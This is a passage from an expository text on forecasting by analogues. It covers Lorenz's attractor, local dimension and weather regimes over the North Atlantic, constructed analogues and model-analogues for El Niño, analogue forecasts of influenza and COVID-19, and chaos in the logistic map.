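Linear regression also requires the relation between analogues and their successors to be roughly linear. For states between the wings of Lorenz's 1963 attractor, it is roughly linear only for a short time. Once every successor has gone to one wing or the other, the relation looks like a step, and no straight line fits it.

### When the successors agree

The spread of the successors can serve as a forecast of the forecast's own error. Platzer and colleagues explain why: the spread of the analogues grows by the same factor J as the error does. If J is large near the present state, the successors scatter and the forecast is probably poor. Where J is small the outcomes are concentrated, and the forecaster can be more confident. (Some forecasts of economic growth rely on the same distinction between concentrated and dispersed outcomes.)

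The spread is unreliable when there are few analogues. Suppose the present state lies on the dividing line between the wings, so each analogue has an even chance of going either way. Three analogues will all go to the same wing a quarter of the time, and the forecaster will be confident for no good reason. Ten analogues will all go to the same wing about once in 500 cases.

Poor analogues already differ from each other at the start, so at short range their spread makes the forecast look less certain than it should. Platzer and Chapron measured how many stored states analogue forecasts needed, in a noisy version of Lorenz's 1963 system, to match forecasts started from the exact present state. For a forecast about one day ahead, the average matched with around 1,000 states, which they equate to some 20 years of weather records. The spread needed about 6,000 states, or 120 years. The spread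 stayed too wide until about four days ahead, when the unmeasured disturbances had become more important than the imperfect matches.

The other distortion makes forecasts look too certain. In sparsely visited places such as the tips of the wings, nearly all the analogues lie on the side nearer the middle of the attractor, so they share an error. Their successors may agree closely and all be wrong in the same direction. The forecaster can't detect this from the spread, but can check for it by comparing the average of the analogues with the present state.

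False neighbours can scatter the successors even in a regular system, so a wide spread is not by itself evidence of chaos. If a forecaster matches the pendulum on position alone, the successors of 0.50 form two groups, at 0.87 and 0, and their average of 0.43 never appears among the readings.

The successors of false neighbours can also agree with one another. If sea temperatures affect next week's weather and the search leaves them out, the matches may all come from years with a warm sea. However well their successors agree, they will then give a poor forecast in a year when the sea is cold.

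### Local dimension over the North Atlantic

Faranda and colleagues estimated the local dimension of the atmosphere from daily maps of sea-level air pressure over the North Atlantic and Europe from 1948 to 2015. For each day, they used the 2 percent of other days with the most similar maps, about 500 in all. The local dimension ranged from 3 to 20, with an average of 13, and was higher and more variable in winter than in summer. *Generalized dimensions, large deviations and the distribution of rare events* (2018) gives a similar range for the same region and years, from 4 to 25 with an average of about 12.

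*Persistence* is the average time the flow stays close to a given state. In the most extreme cases, estimates ranged from just over one day to about three days.

Dimension and persistence both depend on the weather pattern. The lowest dimensions occurred in the positive phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation, when pressure is unusually low near Iceland and unusually high near the Azores, and strong westerly winds carry storms to Europe. Several historic storms occurred on days of very low dimension. The most persistent states belonged to the negative phase, when that pressure difference is weak. The highest dimensions occurred during *blocking*, when an area of high pressure stays in place and diverts the westerlies, a pattern forecasters already knew was hard to predict.

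To test whether dimension and persistence measure predictability, Faranda and colleagues compared them with the spread of 11 forecasts that an American weather model produced from slightly different starting states, for 2000 to 2015. The correlation with the spread reached 0.42 for the inverse of persistence and 0.2 for dimension, so persistence accounts for at most about 18 percent of the variation in spread and dimension for 4 percent. Part of the correlation came from the seasons, but it remained significant without them.

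Dimension is a weaker guide to predictability than persistence, partly because it can change within a few days. *The hammam effect* cautions that dimension therefore does not behave like medium-range forecast error, and that persistence is more directly related to that error.

The estimates themselves may also be unreliable. The local dimension is a property of very close neighbours, and 68 years of maps contain few of those. By the formula of Platzer and colleagues, with 25,000 daily maps and a dimension of 13, the closest match is 62 percent as far away as the 500th, so the whole estimate rests on mediocre matches in a narrow band of distances. When Faranda and colleagues repeated the calculation with a second reanalysis of the same atmosphere, the daily dimensions from the two correlated at only 0.47, and the persistence values at 0.61. They did check that their method, unlike those of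 the 1980s, does not return falsely low values for random fields of the same size.

An estimate can also be low simply because the atmosphere visits a state often. On a flat surface, which has two dimensions everywhere, the estimate falls below 2 where points crowd around one spot and rises above 2 where they thin out. To test how much this matters, Platzer, Chapron and Messori (2025), in *Disentangling density and geometry in weather regime dimensions using stochastic twins*, generated 20 sets of random data. These visited each region about as often as the real winter atmosphere of 1979 to 2023 and had a similar memory from day to day, but had the same number of independent variables everywhere.

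They then estimated the local dimension of each real day twice, once with analogues from the real record and once with analogues from the random data. The two estimates correlated at 0.53, so at least a quarter of the variation in local dimension comes from how often the atmosphere visits each state. A better random model might account for more.

States that the atmosphere visits often are a good place to start looking for analogues, because they have more and closer matches. But a low estimate of a state's local dimension isn't evidence that fewer variables govern the weather that day, or that the states that follow it and its analogues will stay close together for longer.

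### Weather regimes

Meteorologists group the large-scale flow into a few recurring patterns called *weather regimes*. For the North Atlantic in winter there are usually four: the two phases of the North Atlantic Oscillation, a blocking high over Scandinavia, and a ridge of high pressure over the Atlantic. Researchers usually reduce each day's map to a few numbers, sometimes only three, and use a computer to sort the days into clusters. Others define regimes as states in which the large-scale flow barely changes.

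Days in the same regime are only very loose analogues of one another. The winters from 1979 to 2023 contain about 4,000 days, or roughly 1,000 for each regime, so a forecaster has plenty of past cases. But those cases differ a great deal, so the days that followed them can only give odds, such as the chance of a cold spell in Europe. Regimes do shift those odds, and they are also related to energy production and demand.

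It is less clear whether the four regimes are real features of the atmosphere or convenient labels. The clusters overlap heavily, they change with the years analysed, and there is no objective way to choose their number. The local dimension falls when the flow is close to the centre of a regime and rises during transitions, but this may not be independent evidence that the regimes are real. Platzer, Chapron and Messori found nearly the same fall with their random data, and concluded that it mostly reflects how often the atmosphere visits those states, which is the same information that the clustering uses. They did not test persistence, so the finding that some regimes last longer than others still stands.

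## Smaller regions, combined analogues and simulated libraries in weather and climate

Days in the same weather regime resemble each other only loosely, so they can do little more than change the estimated odds of what comes next. Forecasters who wanted more from past weather kept looking for close matches but changed what had to match. Some compared only a smaller region, some combined old maps to match the current one, and some matched a computer model's forecasts instead of observed weather. Others added simulated weather to the library of past states.

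### A circle of 900 kilometres

By the late 1980s meteorologists had practically given up on analogues for short-range forecasts, because 30 years of maps held no good match for the large-scale flow on a given day. In 1989 van den Dool proposed matching a much smaller area, since the weather over a town 12 hours from now depends on conditions nearby and hardly at all on those on the far side of the hemisphere. To forecast the height of the 500-millibar surface above a single point 12 hours ahead, he compared maps only within about 900 kilometres of it. Weather outside that circle would have to travel faster than about 75 kilometres an hour to reach the centre in time.

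He tested this with 3,000 winter forecasts for a point over West Virginia. To beat persistence, an analogue had to differ from the present map by no more than about 40 metres. A 15-year library almost always contained one that close, and the average difference was 33 metres. A few percent of the matches agreed to within the error of the observations. Finding a match that close for the whole hemisphere would take some 10³⁰ years of records.

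Averaging the five best analogues gave 12-hour forecasts over the eastern United States with a typical error of 52 metres. Forecast and actual departures from normal correlated at 0.95, but this overstates the method's skill because the map changes little in 12 hours. Forecast and actual changes over the 12 hours correlated at 0.77. The forecast highs and lows kept their full strength, unlike those in the Navy's averages of ten hemispheric maps. Five maps that match this closely probably have their highs and lows in nearly the same places, so averaging weakens them little.

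Van den Dool then made forecasts for 25 points on a map about 2,000 kilometres across, choosing different analogues for each point. Together, the 25 forecasts formed a map that looked like real weather. He searched the library again for matches to these forecast maps to extend the forecasts to 24 hours, and their advantage over persistence grew.

The second search is necessary because a small area soon fills with weather from outside it. Forecasting 24 hours ahead in one step would require a circle with twice the radius and so four times the area. If the number of independent patterns grew in proportion, say from 3 to 12, the library needed for a match within a tenth would grow from 1,000 states to a trillion. Forecasting in two steps keeps the circles small, because each point gets its incoming weather from the forecasts for its neighbours. But points near the upwind edge of the map have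 no neighbours to supply this weather, and at 75 kilometres an hour, weather from beyond the edge crosses the whole map in 27 hours.

### Mixing old maps into a new one

Van den Dool's other proposal, in 1994, was to combine past states into a *constructed analogue* when the record contains no close match. Suppose the sea is now 1.0 degree warmer than normal in the eastern Pacific and 0.5 degrees warmer in the Indian Ocean. In one past year the two figures were 2.0 and 0, and in another they were 0 and 1.0. Neither year is close, but half of the first plus half of the second gives the present state exactly. If the eastern Pacific was 1.2 degrees above normal six months after the first state and 0.2 after the second, the forecast for six months from now is half of 1.2 plus half of 0.2, or 0.7 degrees above normal.

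With many past states x₁, x₂, … and their successors y₁, y₂, …, the forecaster looks for weights a₁, a₂, … such that

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … = x

where x is the present state. The forecast is a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … Weights can be negative or greater than one.

*CPC Constructed Analogue (CA) Statistical Model*, from 2009, describes one such system at the Climate Prediction Center, the part of the US weather service that makes its seasonal forecasts. The system summarises the temperature of the world's oceans with five large-scale patterns in each of the four preceding three-month periods, which makes 20 numbers. If those numbers were independent, finding a single past year that matched them all to within a tenth would take about 10²⁰ years of records. But 20 past years that differ enough from one another can be combined to match them exactly.

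There is a catch, which shows up with a single variable. A record of several years then allows many sets of weights, and the usual choice is the smallest ones that work:

aₖ = x · xₖ / (x₁² + x₂² + …)

Putting these into the forecast gives

forecast = x · (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (x₁² + x₂² + …)

The fraction is the slope of an ordinary regression line through the origin. Michael Tippett and Timothy DelSole showed in 2013 that the same holds with many variables. A constructed analogue is therefore a linear regression fitted to the whole record. It assumes that doubling the strength of a state doubles its consequences, and that reversing the state reverses them. Such a forecast would fail badly in Lorenz's 1963 system, where two similar states can end up on opposite wings.

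The constructed analogue does well where the relation is close to linear. Van den Dool found it conclusively better than natural analogues at inferring surface weather in the United States from a simultaneous upper-air map, though this is not a forecast. In *Performance and analysis of the constructed analogue method*, Van den Dool, Huang and Fan made monthly forecasts for the United States from 1981 to 2001. They built analogues from evaporation, temperature, rainfall and soil moisture in turn, and used each to forecast all four. Matching on soil moisture gave the best forecasts of every variable. The best variable to match can therefore differ from the one being forecast. A search on temperature alone would find many false neighbours, with similar temperatures but different soil moisture.

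### Matching forecasts with past forecasts

Equation-based models now forecast the general flow well for several days, but they have habitual errors at particular places, such as too much wind in a sheltered valley. The *analogue ensemble*, which Luca Delle Monache and co-authors introduced in 2013, uses analogues to correct them. For one place and one time ahead, it works as follows:

1. Run the weather model.
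2. Search an archive of the same model's old forecasts, for the same place and the same time ahead, for those most like the new one.
3. Look up what the instruments measured on those occasions.
4. Use these measurements as the forecast, with their spread as its uncertainty.

Suppose the model predicts a wind of 8 metres per second at a wind farm. On the five occasions when it predicted something very similar, the measured winds were 6.1, 6.4, 6.9, 7.0 and 7.6. The corrected forecast is their average, 6.8, with a likely range of about 6 to 8.

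The usual distance between the new forecast F and an old one A adds up a few predictors, such as wind speed, wind direction, temperature and pressure:

distance = Σᵢ (wᵢ/σᵢ) · √( Σⱼ [Fᵢ(t+j) − Aᵢ(t′+j)]² )

Here t and t′ are the times for which the two forecasts were made, j runs over a short window around them, σᵢ is the typical variation of predictor i, and wᵢ is its weight. Because of the window, a wind that is about to rise doesn't match one that is about to fall.

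Delle Monache and co-authors tested the method on forecasts of wind and temperature up to 48 hours ahead at 550 weather stations in the United States, using an archive of only 12 to 15 months. The analogue ensemble did as well as or better than statistically corrected forecasts from an ensemble of 21 model runs, and it needed only one new model run per forecast.

Such a short archive is enough only because the model has already dealt with the large-scale flow and the search compares a handful of numbers. Four hundred old forecasts are enough to find a match within a tenth in fewer than three independent variables. Models produce hundreds of variables, and a search that ignores most of them may return forecasts that agree on the chosen few but describe physically different weather. *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting* (2021) raises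 this objection and also objects that the distance adds the predictors together, so it can't represent predictors that matter only in combination. It proposes a nonlinear measure of similarity, learned from a much larger pool of variables.

The archive of forecasts also has to come from the current version of the model. An upgrade can change the model's systematic errors, and corrections based on the old forecasts would then no longer fit.

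### Drawing possible weather from past days

An energy company planning for the next month may find many plausible weather sequences more useful than a single best guess. Paparella and colleagues produced artificial sunspot records by repeatedly picking one of the nearest neighbours at random. Yiou and Déandréis, in *Stochastic Ensemble Climate Forecast with an Analogue Model*, did much the same with maps of air pressure. For each day since 1948, they found the 20 days in other years with the most similar maps. Their generator picks one of the 20 at random, favouring good matches and similar calendar dates, then moves to the day that followed it and picks again from that day's 20 analogues. Repeating this day by day gives one sequence, and they drew 100 sequences for each forecast.

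One study used a map of the North Atlantic to forecast the strength of the North Atlantic Oscillation, and a smaller map of western Europe to forecast temperatures in five cities. In tests from 1970 to 2010, the forecast average of the Oscillation over the next five days correlated with the outcome at 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the season, and the ten-day average at 0.45 to 0.77. A simple linear model with random noise reached 0.58 for five days, so the analogues added some skill.

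These are averages over the whole period, and a ten-day average includes the first few days, which are the easiest to forecast. The individual sequences drift back to normal weather after about ten days. For the Oscillation, the correlation was still significant at 20 days but not beyond 40. The temperature forecasts still had a little skill at 80 days, but Yiou and Déandréis call this skill artificial. Much of it comes from the seasons, since the generator is more likely to pick analogues from the same time of year.

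The generator uses only days that really happened, so it can produce a longer run of hot days than any on record, but not a day hotter than the hottest in its library.

### El Niño from sixty years of records

Analogues should work better for El Niño than for daily weather, because the ocean changes slowly and mostly in a few broad patterns. But good records of the tropical Pacific begin only around 1950.

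By September 2014, forecasters had been expecting an El Niño for months, but it had not arrived. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* describes a search for similar years. The search compared the previous 13 months of temperature in Niño-3.4, a central stretch of the equatorial Pacific, giving the latest months about six times the weight of the earliest. Of the six best matches from 1950 to 2013, three led to a winter with no El Niño and three to an El Niño of at least moderate strength. Their January temperatures ranged from 0.3 degrees below normal to 1.4 above. The midpoint of that range is 0.55 above normal, and the official threshold for El Niño is 0.5, so the analogues gave almost no help in predicting whether one would occur.

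Forecasts from the six analogue years were somewhat better than forecasts from six years picked at random, but more widely spread than those from the best models. The search had few cases to choose from and did not account for the warm water below the surface. Two Septembers can have the same surface temperatures but very different amounts of heat stored underneath, and this heat affects how an El Niño develops.

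### El Niño from thousands of simulated years

Climate model simulations can supply years that the observed record lacks. In *Skillful Climate Forecasts of the Tropical Indo-Pacific Ocean Using Model-Analogs*, Ding, Newman and colleagues (2018) searched 6,500 years of existing simulations from four research models for states like the observed one. The simulations already contain what followed each of these *model-analogues*, so a forecast can be made without running the models again.

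They matched monthly maps of surface temperature and sea surface height across the tropical Indian and Pacific Oceans. The sea surface is higher where there is more warm water below. Forecasts were substantially worse when they matched temperature alone. They compared only maps from the same calendar month, so each simulated year supplied one candidate, and they averaged the 15 best matches from each model.

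Taking the starting point from the simulation also avoids a problem in ordinary seasonal forecasting, because a model-analogue already lies on the model's own attractor. A model started from the observed ocean is in a state it would never reach by itself, and it quickly drifts back towards its own climate, which spoils the forecast. The NOAA Physical Sciences Laboratory's *Skillful climate forecasts of the tropical Indo-Pacific Ocean using model-analogs* calls the initial mismatch "initialization shock".

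Ding and colleagues compared the results with ordinary six-month-ahead forecasts from versions of the same four models, for start dates between 1982 and 2009. The table gives the average correlation between forecast and observed temperature maps over the whole region.

| Climate model | Simulated years searched | Model-analogues | Ordinary forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM2.1 | 4,000 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
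| CCSM4 | 1,100 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| CM2.5 FLOR | 700 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| CESM1 | 700 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Over the whole region, the ordinary forecasts were slightly better than the analogues for three of the four models. In Niño-3.4, the area that matters most for El Niño, the analogues were significantly better for CM2.1 and CCSM4 and about equal for the other two, even though the method only looks up similar states.

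It is also puzzling, because the matches were mediocre. Even where they were best, the average of the 15 analogues differed from the observed temperatures by about 0.4 standard deviations. Lengthening the library beyond about 500 years brought only modest gains, and most of the improvement from averaging came from the first five analogues.

Part of the answer is that fine detail matters little. When Ding and colleagues matched only the 10 to 20 largest patterns, the forecasts were nearly as good. The other part is that El Niño behaves almost linearly over these periods. In a linear system, averaging the states that followed the analogues gives the same result as averaging the analogues first and then running that average forward. Individual analogues can therefore be some way off, as long as their errors cancel.

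Ding and colleagues tested the linearity by reversing the observed state, so that warm areas became cold and cold areas warm. They found analogues of the reversed state, followed them forward, and reversed the result. In a perfectly linear system, this would work as well as the ordinary search. It did nearly as well over most of the region, but all four models showed substantial differences in the far eastern Pacific, off South America. A constructed analogue, which is linear everywhere, is therefore likely to be least reliable there.

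A simulated library inherits the errors of the model that produced it. CM2.1 had by far the longest library, yet its forecasts were no better than those from CESM1's 700 years. Its simulation used 1860 greenhouse gas levels and had other biases, and none of its states matched the observed temperatures of both the eastern and western Pacific at once. A longer library does not reduce errors of this kind, as Platzer and colleagues found with their altered version of the 1963 system. In a later test of the same kind, which used 28 climate models and covered 1961 to 2015, the models with poorer rainfall forecasts generally had an equatorial Pacific that was too cold and too dry.

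### The El Niño of 2026

The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) of 12 November gave that year's El Niño about a 60 percent chance of exceeding every event since 1950. The comparison uses an index that subtracts the average warming of the tropics, so that events decades apart can be compared. An El Niño that strong would have no close analogue in the observed record. The official outlook combines many models from North America and abroad, and the discussion lists no analogue years.

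Past events still help in predicting an El Niño's effects elsewhere. The main expectations in NOAA's *El Nino looms large over U.S. Winter Outlook* (2026) are a warmer North and a wetter South and East, broadly what earlier El Niño winters would suggest. This is a very loose analogue because it matches only one feature of the ocean and ignores everything else about the winter. The Climate Prediction Center accordingly says the typical effects are more likely but "not guaranteed", even with a very strong event.

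Constructed analogues and simulated libraries only partly overcome the lack of precedent. A constructed analogue can reach an unprecedented strength by giving past events weights greater than one, but this assumes that a stronger El Niño is a scaled-up version of a weaker one. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), an update of 30 November, reports that the latest weekly temperatures were 5.2 degrees above normal off South America, 2.4 in Niño-3.4 and only 0.3 farther west. The event was thus most extreme where Ding and colleagues found the largest departures from linearity. Their simulated libraries also matched the peaks of the great El Niños of 1982–83 and 1997–98 less well than other states. Their forecasts still caught both events six months ahead, so a poor match does not necessarily ruin the forecast.

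### Learning which places must match

Researchers know roughly where to look for matches when forecasting El Niño, but they are much less sure what should match when forecasting next month's temperature in the American Midwest. Searching the Midwest alone returns false neighbours because it leaves out influences from elsewhere. Good matches become rare when the search covers the whole globe, because past states must then also agree in places that make no difference to the forecast.

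Landsberg, Newman and Barnes (2025), in *AI-Informed Model-Analogs …*, let a neural network decide, using an approach that Jamin Rader and Elizabeth Barnes had introduced in 2023. It gives every point j on the globe a weight wⱼ, and the distance between two maps x and y becomes

d = average over all points of [wⱼ(xⱼ − yⱼ)]²

In training, the network receives pairs of maps and predicts how different their outcomes will be in the target region:

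predicted difference in outcomes = a·d + b

The network then adjusts the weights, along with a and b, to bring its predictions closer to the actual differences. The weights must average 1, so the network can raise the weight of one place only by lowering that of others. Because a can't be negative, the network never predicts a larger difference in outcomes for closer maps. After training, the forecaster uses the weights in an ordinary analogue search. The forecast still consists of outcomes that a climate model has simulated, since the network only sets the weights and doesn't forecast the weather directly, as some other networks do.

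The library came from 19 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100, nearly 4,800 years in all, with the long-term warming removed. The researchers tested the weights on simulations the network was not trained on and on a reanalysis of the real atmosphere since 1940. They compared the results with unweighted searches of the target region and of the whole globe, and with persistence and climatology. The table shows how much the learned weights raised the skill score.

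| Forecast | Measure | Gain on simulated data | Gain on reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest summer temperature, next month | Average error | 17% | 51% |
| Midwest summer temperature, next month | Error of the forecast probabilities | 5% | 48% |
| North Atlantic winter winds, next two months | Share of correct categories | 6% | 1% |
| North Atlantic winter winds, next two months | Error of the forecast probabilities | 19% | 13% |

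The 51 percent gain is small in absolute terms. The skill score measures the share of a climatological forecast's error that a method removes, and at this range all methods remove little. If the score rises from 0.10 to 0.15, for example, the gain is 50 percent, but the error falls only from 90 to 85 percent of climatology's. The reanalysis also contains only about 255 summer months, so the difference between 17 and 51 percent may be largely chance. The weights probably help, but it is unclear by how much. In a limited comparison, the forecasts were about as good as those from operational models.

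The method was most useful for unusual months. When Landsberg and colleagues kept only the forecasts farthest from normal, the skill of the weighted search rose markedly, but the regional search improved only slightly. Forecasters can use this because they know how extreme a forecast is before they know the outcome.

For Midwest summers, the weights were high in the Midwest itself, across the northern middle latitudes and around Indonesia. For the North Atlantic winds, they were high in areas including the part of the Pacific where El Niño occurs. To find out which areas mattered, Landsberg and colleagues set some of the weights to zero and repeated the forecasts. Surface temperature was more useful than the winds of the previous months, and leaving out the Northern Hemisphere harmed the forecasts much more than leaving out the Southern. Removing only the smallest weights improved the forecasts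 slightly, as one would expect if many places merely make good matches harder to find.

Both the library and the weights came from a single climate model, CESM2. If that model links Midwestern summers to the wrong part of the ocean, the network will learn to match on that part. The gains on the reanalysis suggest that the model's links are at least partly right. Landsberg and colleagues propose adding the reanalysis to the library and adjusting the weights with real data, a step that improved forecasts several years ahead in related work by Martin Fernandez and Barnes.

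## Epidemics, animal populations and exchange rates

Climate scientists can add thousands of simulated years to a library because they know the equations for air and water fairly well. Epidemiologists, ecologists and economists have less reliable equations and shorter records, often just a few hundred noisy numbers. Sugihara and May forecast measles and plankton in 1990 and suggested that delay vectors could work even on records like these. Later researchers tested the idea on influenza, fish and currencies and compared it with existing methods.

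### Influenza in France

Since 1984 a network of French doctors called Sentinelles has reported how many patients come in with sudden fever, aching muscles and respiratory symptoms. In *Prediction of the Spread of Influenza Epidemics by the Method of Analogues*, Viboud, Boëlle and colleagues (2003) used 938 consecutive weeks of these reports, from 1984 to 2002, to forecast cases one to ten weeks ahead for the whole country and each of its 21 regions. They compared their forecasts with those of autoregressive models, which predict each week's cases as a fixed weighted sum of the previous weeks' cases.

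| Regional forecasts | Correlation with outcome, 1 week ahead | 10 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Analogues | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Autoregressive models | 0.73 | −0.09 |

At one week the two methods are fairly close in accuracy. At ten weeks the autoregressive forecasts are useless, probably because a fixed linear rule can continue a rise or let it fade but contains no information about how epidemics end. An analogue comes from a complete past epidemic, so the record that follows it includes the peak and the decline.

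The gap at ten weeks overstates the skill of analogues, because influenza comes every winter and forecasting the usual number of cases for the time of year would almost certainly have done better than −0.09. As with the Navy's weather maps, the seasonal average is the harder baseline to beat at long range.

The Sentinelles network adopted the method for short-range forecasts of influenza and acute diarrhoea. Sentiweb's *Prédiction des incidences par la méthode des analogues* (2018) describes how the network forecasts three weeks of influenza cases by matching the last five weeks with similar past periods. Each match is weighted by one divided by its distance from the current pattern. If a match at distance 10 was followed by 300 cases and another at distance 20 by 360, the closer one gets twice the weight and the forecast is 320.

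Five consecutive weekly counts rise and fall together, so they contain perhaps two or three independent numbers, such as the current level and how fast it is changing. In that case, 938 weeks would be enough for a decent match under the waiting-time formula. But most of those weeks fall outside the epidemic season. The 2003 library held about 18 past winters per region for the weeks around a peak, when forecasts matter most.

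A longer record helps less than one would hope, because French influenza has changed. Souty, Amoros and colleagues (2019), in *Influenza epidemics observed in primary care from 1984 to 2017 in France*, found that epidemics became smaller over the period. The first weeks of a winter from the 1980s may match those of the current season, but the epidemic that followed may have reached a size that is now rare. Some winters have no counterpart in the record. *Integrating information from historical data into mechanistic models for influenza forecasting* uses the French seasons from 1985 to 2019 to keep an equation-based model within historical bounds, and leaves out 2009–10, the winter of the swine flu pandemic.

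Case counts also omit factors that affect transmission. Moniz, Buczak and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting influenza with dynamical methods*, added climate data to the search because weather may affect how well the virus survives outside the body. Without these data, two weeks with equal case counts but different weather could be false neighbours.

### A simulated library for a new disease

A new disease has no past epidemics to search for analogues. For COVID-19, *Learning from the past* (Morel, Morel and Alvarez, 2023) pooled the records of 61 regions of the world, so that forecasts for a region early in a wave could use records from one further along. The forecasts still started only after 150 days of counts.

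Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, built the library before the outbreak instead, much as Ding and colleagues had used simulated oceans for El Niño. Their simulations start from the standard equations for an epidemic, in which S, I and R are the shares of the population that are susceptible, infectious and recovered:

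dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate of transmission and γ the rate of recovery. When nearly everyone is susceptible, each infected person infects β/γ others on average, a ratio called the basic reproduction number. Murph and colleagues ran the equations with values of this number from about 1.1 to 19.2, a range that includes influenza, dengue and COVID-19. Each run gives only one wave, so they joined several waves with random offsets, rescaled them and added noise.

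The forecast then compares the last five weeks of real counts with 18,387 simulated stretches, using week-to-week changes because the simulated epidemics come in many sizes. It keeps the 4,422 nearest stretches and takes the median of what followed them. A computer search chose these three numbers to minimise the error on a separate set of simulated epidemics, so they did not depend on any real outbreak.

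Keeping 4,422 out of 18,387 means keeping 24 percent of the library, so the analogues are very loose. They are more like days that share a weather regime than days with closely matching weather maps. In effect, the method sorts the present into a broad type, such as "rising but slowing", and forecasts the typical continuation of that type. This is probably sensible with noisy weekly counts, because a very close match would mostly be matching the noise.

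The equations also show why such forecasts can't work far ahead. Early in an outbreak, when S is close to 1, infections grow at the rate β − γ. A disease with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.25 per day and one with β = 0.35 and γ = 0.1 both grow at 0.25 per day, so their early curves are identical. If nothing stops them, the first, with a reproduction number of 2, infects about 80 percent of the population, and the second, with a reproduction number of 3.5, infects about 97 percent. A forecaster can't distinguish the two from early case counts, however many past outbreaks the library contains.

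Once about 11 weeks of data had arrived, Murph and colleagues based their uncertainty estimates on the method's own recent errors. They didn't use the spread of the successors because they had deliberately filled the library with as many kinds of outbreak as they could, and a more varied library would give a wider spread whatever the real epidemic was doing. The model they fitted to the errors has variance μ + μ²/r, where μ is the forecast and r is estimated. For a forecast of 10,000 cases and r = 4, the standard deviation is about 5,000.

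### How good the synthetic method was

Murph and colleagues tested the synthetic method against forecasts that teams had submitted to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub during the pandemic. They forecast weekly cases in each US state one to four weeks ahead, from August 2020 to March 2023, using only the data available on each date, including any errors in it. The method had a lower average error than about 78 percent of the 57 models it could be compared with. It also beat about 76 percent of 54 models on the *weighted interval score*, which penalises forecast ranges for being too wide and for missing the outcome.

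The teams it beat were working during an emergency. Murph and colleagues acknowledge that they had years to develop the method and knew throughout how well it did on the real data, although they never tuned it on those data. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *How synthetic disease outbreaks help predict real ones* (2025) also calls the study retroactive.

The competing models were also weak. Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Synthetic and Genetic Data to Improve Epidemic Forecasting* that only 7 of the 22 models of COVID-19 cases in the official comparison beat persistence, the forecast that next week will be like this week. Beating three quarters of these models could therefore mean little more than beating persistence. A better sign is that the synthetic method also beat at least half of the ten strongest models, those about as good as persistence or better. This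 was true for any end date after October 2020. Before that, the method had missed a dip in cases.

Its forecast ranges were wide, but they contained the outcome about as often as they should have, with slight shortfalls for the ranges meant to cover 80 percent of outcomes or more. In late July 2020, the range for California four weeks ahead extended above 350,000 cases a week. Murph and colleagues defend this by noting that California later had 852,280 cases in one week. But that was in the Omicron wave of winter 2021–22, which was caused by a later variant and doesn't show whether the range was right for August 2020.

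In the 2026 study, Osthus and colleagues kept the idea of a simulated library but replaced the search with a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind modern language models. It learns a rule from the simulated epidemics and applies it to the latest 20 weeks. They trained versions on about 2,000 real records of other respiratory diseases, about 36,000 simulated records, and both together.

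Every version beat persistence on COVID-19 cases in the US states. The average error was 93 percent of persistence's for the worst version and 78 percent for the best, which was trained on both real and simulated data. Training on simulated data alone worked better than training on real data alone. The quantity of data does not fully explain this, because differences remained when Osthus and colleagues gave each network the same number of examples. A simulated library can contain kinds of outbreak that nobody has recorded, which may matter more than realism.

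The networks also did better with genetic data. At the Omicron peak in early 2022, the versions given only total cases forecast a flat line or a mild fall, while those given a separate series for each variant correctly forecast a steep drop. Two epidemics with the same total can have very different futures if a variant is growing in one and dying out in the other, so a match on total cases alone can easily be a false neighbour. These results are somewhat optimistic, though, because Osthus and colleagues used case counts as corrected in 2023 and ignored the weeks it takes for genetic sequences to become public.

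### The influenza rounds of 2025 and 2026

Real-time use is a stricter test. For its FluSight project, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions from outside teams and combines them into one *ensemble* forecast. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 25, 2026* (2026) lists 41 forecasts from 32 groups, and its *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) lists 53 forecasts from 43 groups by early December. Both lists include PSI-PROF_MOA, a model from the company Predictive Science, and MOA is the usual abbreviation for the method of analogues. Neither list has a model named after the synthetic method. Los Alamos, where that method was developed, had entries in March, but their names (DoSiDo and ThinMint) don't indicate how they work.

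Analogues are therefore a small part of the official forecast. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently best from season to season, and that ensembles did better overall. Even the ensemble's range can be wide. On 2 December 2026 it forecast between 14,200 and 53,300 admissions for the week ending 19 December.

The hospital record is also very short for a method that needs past cases. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports that in the winter of 2024–25, only the third in which hospital admissions were the target, admissions peaked at more than 50,000 a week, in February instead of December. The peaks of the two earlier winters were below 30,000 and 25,000, so a plain average of successors from those winters could not have reached 50,000. Matching changes rather than levels, or adding simulated winters,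 removes that limit.

### Can analogues beat the correct model?

In 2013 the ecologists Charles Perretti, Stephan Munch and George Sugihara simulated populations from four mathematical models, added noise, and forecast the populations in two ways. The first method used the correct equations, with constants estimated from the data by a common statistical method. The second used nearest neighbours in delay vectors, without the equations. The second method gave better short-term forecasts, both for the simulated populations and for seven laboratory populations of flour beetles, whose dynamics ecologists understand unusually well.

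This could happen because the forecaster knew only the form of the true law and had to estimate its constants, and the estimates were often far from the real values. With the real constants, the forecaster should have done at least as well as one without the law.

The reason is chaos. Take the logistic map, a simple model of a population x that grows at rate r and is limited by crowding:

x(t+1) = r·x(t)·(1 − x(t))

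Start two populations at 0.5, one with r = 3.70 and one with r = 3.71:

| Step | r = 3.70 | r = 3.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

A whole trajectory simulated with r = 3.71 fits a record made with r = 3.70 about as badly as one simulated with almost any other value. A wrong value that produces a steady population can fit better, because a flat line through the middle of the data is never very far off. With r = 2.8, for example, the population settles at 0.64.

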